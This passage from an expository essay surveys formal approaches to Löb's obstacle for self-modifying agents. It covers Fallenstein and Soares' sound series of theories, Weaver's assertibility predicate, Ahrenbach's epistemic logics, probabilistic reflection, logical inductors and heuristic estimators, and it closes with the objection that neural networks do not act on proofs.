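A construction like the diagonal lemma lets the definition of each theory refer to the next. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n by calculation, so each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

It isn't obvious that such theories are consistent. The proof uses the second incompleteness theorem for ZFC:

1. Argue within ZFC and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest code of a proof of a contradiction.
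2. The additional axiom of Tₙ is then trivial, so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con_PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. Now suppose T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by line 3 it proves its own consistency and is inconsistent.

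So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The same holds for the later theories, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both Con(Tₙ₊₁) and its negation. The added axioms are then all true, and the theories are sound.

PA proves that a consistent theory containing Q has no false Π₁ theorems, so each Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A" for every Π₁ sentence A. An agent with a Π₁ goal can therefore build a successor. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", understood as the claim that the world still exists at every time t. Pressing a button at some unspecified time is a Σ₁ goal, so the method does not apply to it and procrastination does not arise.

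Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that compare expected utilities and discount future rewards, so that rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the total. An action is then at least as good as the default if and only if, for all steps s and t, the value of the action up to s, plus the greatest value that could still come after s, is at least the value of the default up to t. If these values are computable, a calculation can check the inequality for each pair s and t, so the claim that the action is at least as good as the default is Π₁.

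The theories still become weaker along the series, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ cannot. But from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. Each agent has a proof that its successor respects the goal, while the people who build the first agent have to assume that ZFC is consistent.

### A licence to act

Weaver leaves the limits on proof as they are and changes the conditions under which an agent may act. He starts with a theory S that contains PA and adds a predicate □, read as "is assertible", which means that the sentence has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include A → □⌜A⌝ for every A, but not the converse □⌜A⌝ → A. They also state that a generalization is assertible if and only if all its instances are. Another axiom states that all of these axioms are assertible. He uses intuitionistic logic for sentences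 that contain □.

The predicate applies to sentences that contain □. Let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬□⌜L⌝. If L holds, the first axiom gives □⌜L⌝ and the equivalence gives ¬□⌜L⌝, so the system proves ¬L. With the missing converse, it could then prove ¬□⌜L⌝ and hence L, contradicting ¬L, but without the converse this argument does not reach a contradiction.

The extended theory, S_□, proves the sentence

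∀x(Pr_S□(x) → □(x)),

that everything it proves is assertible. The axioms are assertible, the rule of inference leads from assertible sentences only to assertible ones, and induction on the length of a proof does the rest. S_□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It proves that each number provably does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the fact that Heck used against selector proofs. It follows that each instance of the consistency statement is assertible, and then that the generalization is.

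None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because S_□ cannot infer A from "A is assertible", and the agent acts without making that inference. Under Weaver's box rule, if A licenses an action, so does □⌜A⌝. This covers the assistant's report that A is provable, as well as two cases that a licence for provable sentences would miss: a proof that every instance of A(n) is provable, and a proof of "A, or A is provable".

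The safety of the box rule depends on the soundness of S. Weaver proves that if S is sound, S_□ does not prove that any false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency is not enough. If S is PA + ¬Con_PA, then S_□ is consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible. It then proves that every other sentence is assertible too, so the rule licenses every action that any sentence would license. The programmer who writes the rule into the agent has to assume that S is sound, because the agent's own system cannot establish this.

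Allowing a successor to act is harder. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the successor only prove theorems, so that the first agent must approve every action. He also gives a scheme for successors that act. Agent i may act if it proves that its action makes Γ assertible at level κᵢ, meaning with κᵢ nested occurrences of □. Each agent's level is one higher than its successor's (κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1). An agent can then approve its successor, because going from the successor's proof to the agent's own conclusion adds exactly one □.

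Natural numbers can't decrease forever, so the constants κ₁, κ₂, … can't all stand for natural numbers. The axioms about them are consistent only because a proof of a contradiction could use just finitely many of them. Weaver admits that the scheme is non-standard and thinks that this is probably unavoidable. The scheme also allows procrastination. Each agent's approved action may be to activate the next agent, and a series of agents that does only this meets every condition but never achieves the goal.

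### Logics of knowledge and belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) looks for the same difficulty in logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In several of these, whoever knows A also knows that they know it. This principle, positive introspection, has the same form as D3. The logics also have counterparts of D1 and D2, so Löb's theorem follows once they allow self-referential sentences. The usual logics of knowledge also assume that whatever someone knows is true, which together with Löb's theorem implies that every sentence is known.

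Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection. In his logics, an agent that believes A need not believe that it believes A, though it must consider it possible that it knows A. Löb's theorem can then no longer be derived. An agent that acts on proofs in PA or a stronger theory cannot use this remedy, because D3, the corresponding principle, holds for ordinary provability and is not an optional axiom.

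Dropping introspection is also not enough for knowledge. Let K mean "the agent knows that", and let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬K(D). If the agent knew D, D would be true, and so the agent would not know D. The agent therefore does not know D. This conclusion is equivalent to D, so D is provable. Ahrenbach keeps the rule that the agent knows whatever is provable, so the agent does know D, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published this argument in 1963, and it does not use introspection. The new logics are consistent as they stand, but they cannot admit the self-referential sentences that prompted the revision.

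Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if PA proves that the other does. Let C be the sentence that both cooperate. If PA proves C, it proves that each program cooperates, so both do. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves Pr_PA(⌜C⌝) → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C. Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. C is in effect a Henkin sentence. Ahrenbach cites a version by Andrew Critch for programs that can search only for proofs of limited length.

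### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to avoid the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by Yudkowsky, presents this as a way for an agent to trust a successor that uses as much mathematics as it does. A function P gives each sentence a probability, and the language has a symbol for P itself. P follows the usual laws of probability and gives the axioms of some consistent theory probability 1. The reflection principle is that for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

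if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to correct statements of its own values, to any finite precision. The four authors used a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that such a function exists.

Tarski's argument does not rule it out, because P is never certain of its exact values. Let D be equivalent to P(⌜D⌝) < 1.

1. Suppose P(D) is less than 1. Choose a rational number b between P(D) and 1.
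2. By the reflection principle, P is certain that P(⌜D⌝) < b, and therefore that D holds. This gives P(D) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So P(D) is 1, and P is certain that P(⌜D⌝) < 1. This is false.
4. By the reflection principle, P is also certain that P(⌜D⌝) is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99, and so on.

The mistake is smaller than any positive number, but it resembles ω-inconsistency, with "has probability 1" in place of "is provable". P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜D⌝) is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, yet for each particular n it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this is not so. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects the system in almost the same form as it affects systems based on proofs. The construction also gives no program for computing P and shows only that P exists.

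In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of this work began, described the logical inductor, a method that a computer can carry out in principle. It assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. A bet on a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

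The prices express a kind of self-trust. Let Pₙ(A) be the price of A on day n, and let m be a later day. Roughly,

Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that tends to 0 as n increases. On the assumption that the later price of A will be above p, the present price is already at least about p. If it were lower, a trader could buy now and profit later. This is calibrated belief, not proof. A logical inductor for PA comes to give a price near 1 to the statement that PA has no contradiction of length up to f(n), for any computable function f. But the price of Con_PA itself converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, since PA neither proves nor refutes it. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and an agent that must approve a successor today doesn't know how far today's prices are from their limit.

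Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a different kind of estimate in 2022. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of informal arguments and return a best guess. By default it would treat two facts as independent, and it would revise the estimate when an argument reveals a connection. Mathematicians already estimate the number of twin primes in this way. In 2024 Christiano and several co-authors added a condition of self-assessment, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is the estimate of Y from the argument π, then

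G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

The condition limits an estimator's bias but not the size of its errors, and nobody has yet found an estimator with all the desired properties. Such an estimator would at best provide calibrated beliefs.

Later work returns to successors but assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated working note, extends a 2025 result that requires the agent to know which choice its later self will find best to the case where this knowledge is wrong by an amount ε. The error carries over to the final result without growing, so the agent never expects to gain more than ε by rewriting itself. For the agent to stay stable in the long run, the error must tend to 0 as the agent learns, uniformly across all the situations that its rewriting could bring about. The note shows what follows from this requirement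 but does not show that a learning agent would meet it.

### Systems that do not act on proofs

An obvious objection to this line of work is that real systems do not choose their actions by searching for proofs. A neural network computes its output from numbers adjusted during training. It does not act on the theorems of a formal system, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Engineers who replace one network with another rely on tests, much as people trust colleagues without proving them sound.

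Fallenstein and Soares concede that agents based on formal logic are unrealistic, but give two reasons for studying them. First, although logic is poorly suited to predicting the physical world, it is well suited to reasoning about source code, and very high confidence in some property of the new code may be desirable when a system rewrites itself. Second, they expect similar problems in systems without formal proofs. As evidence, they cite the probabilistic system that procrastinates and the button argument, which seems to require only that an agent trust its successor enough.

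The second reason is weaker. The probabilistic system was designed as a close analogue of a formal theory that trusts itself, so it unsurprisingly has the same fault. The button argument also depends on an agent that is indifferent to delay, and an agent that loses a little with each postponement would have a reason to press the button now. The first reason is stronger, though it applies only to properties precise enough to state formally. It may be possible to prove that a new program never writes to a certain part of memory, for example, but there is no agreed formal version of the claim that it will treat people well.

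The split between suggester and verifier is one part of the formal picture that matches current practice. A program writes proofs for Lean, and Lean's kernel verifies them. Nobody has to trust the program, even if it is a neural network whose workings no one understands, because the kernel rejects every incorrect proof. Self-trust becomes an issue again only if someone wants to use a proof checked by the old kernel to justify replacing it.
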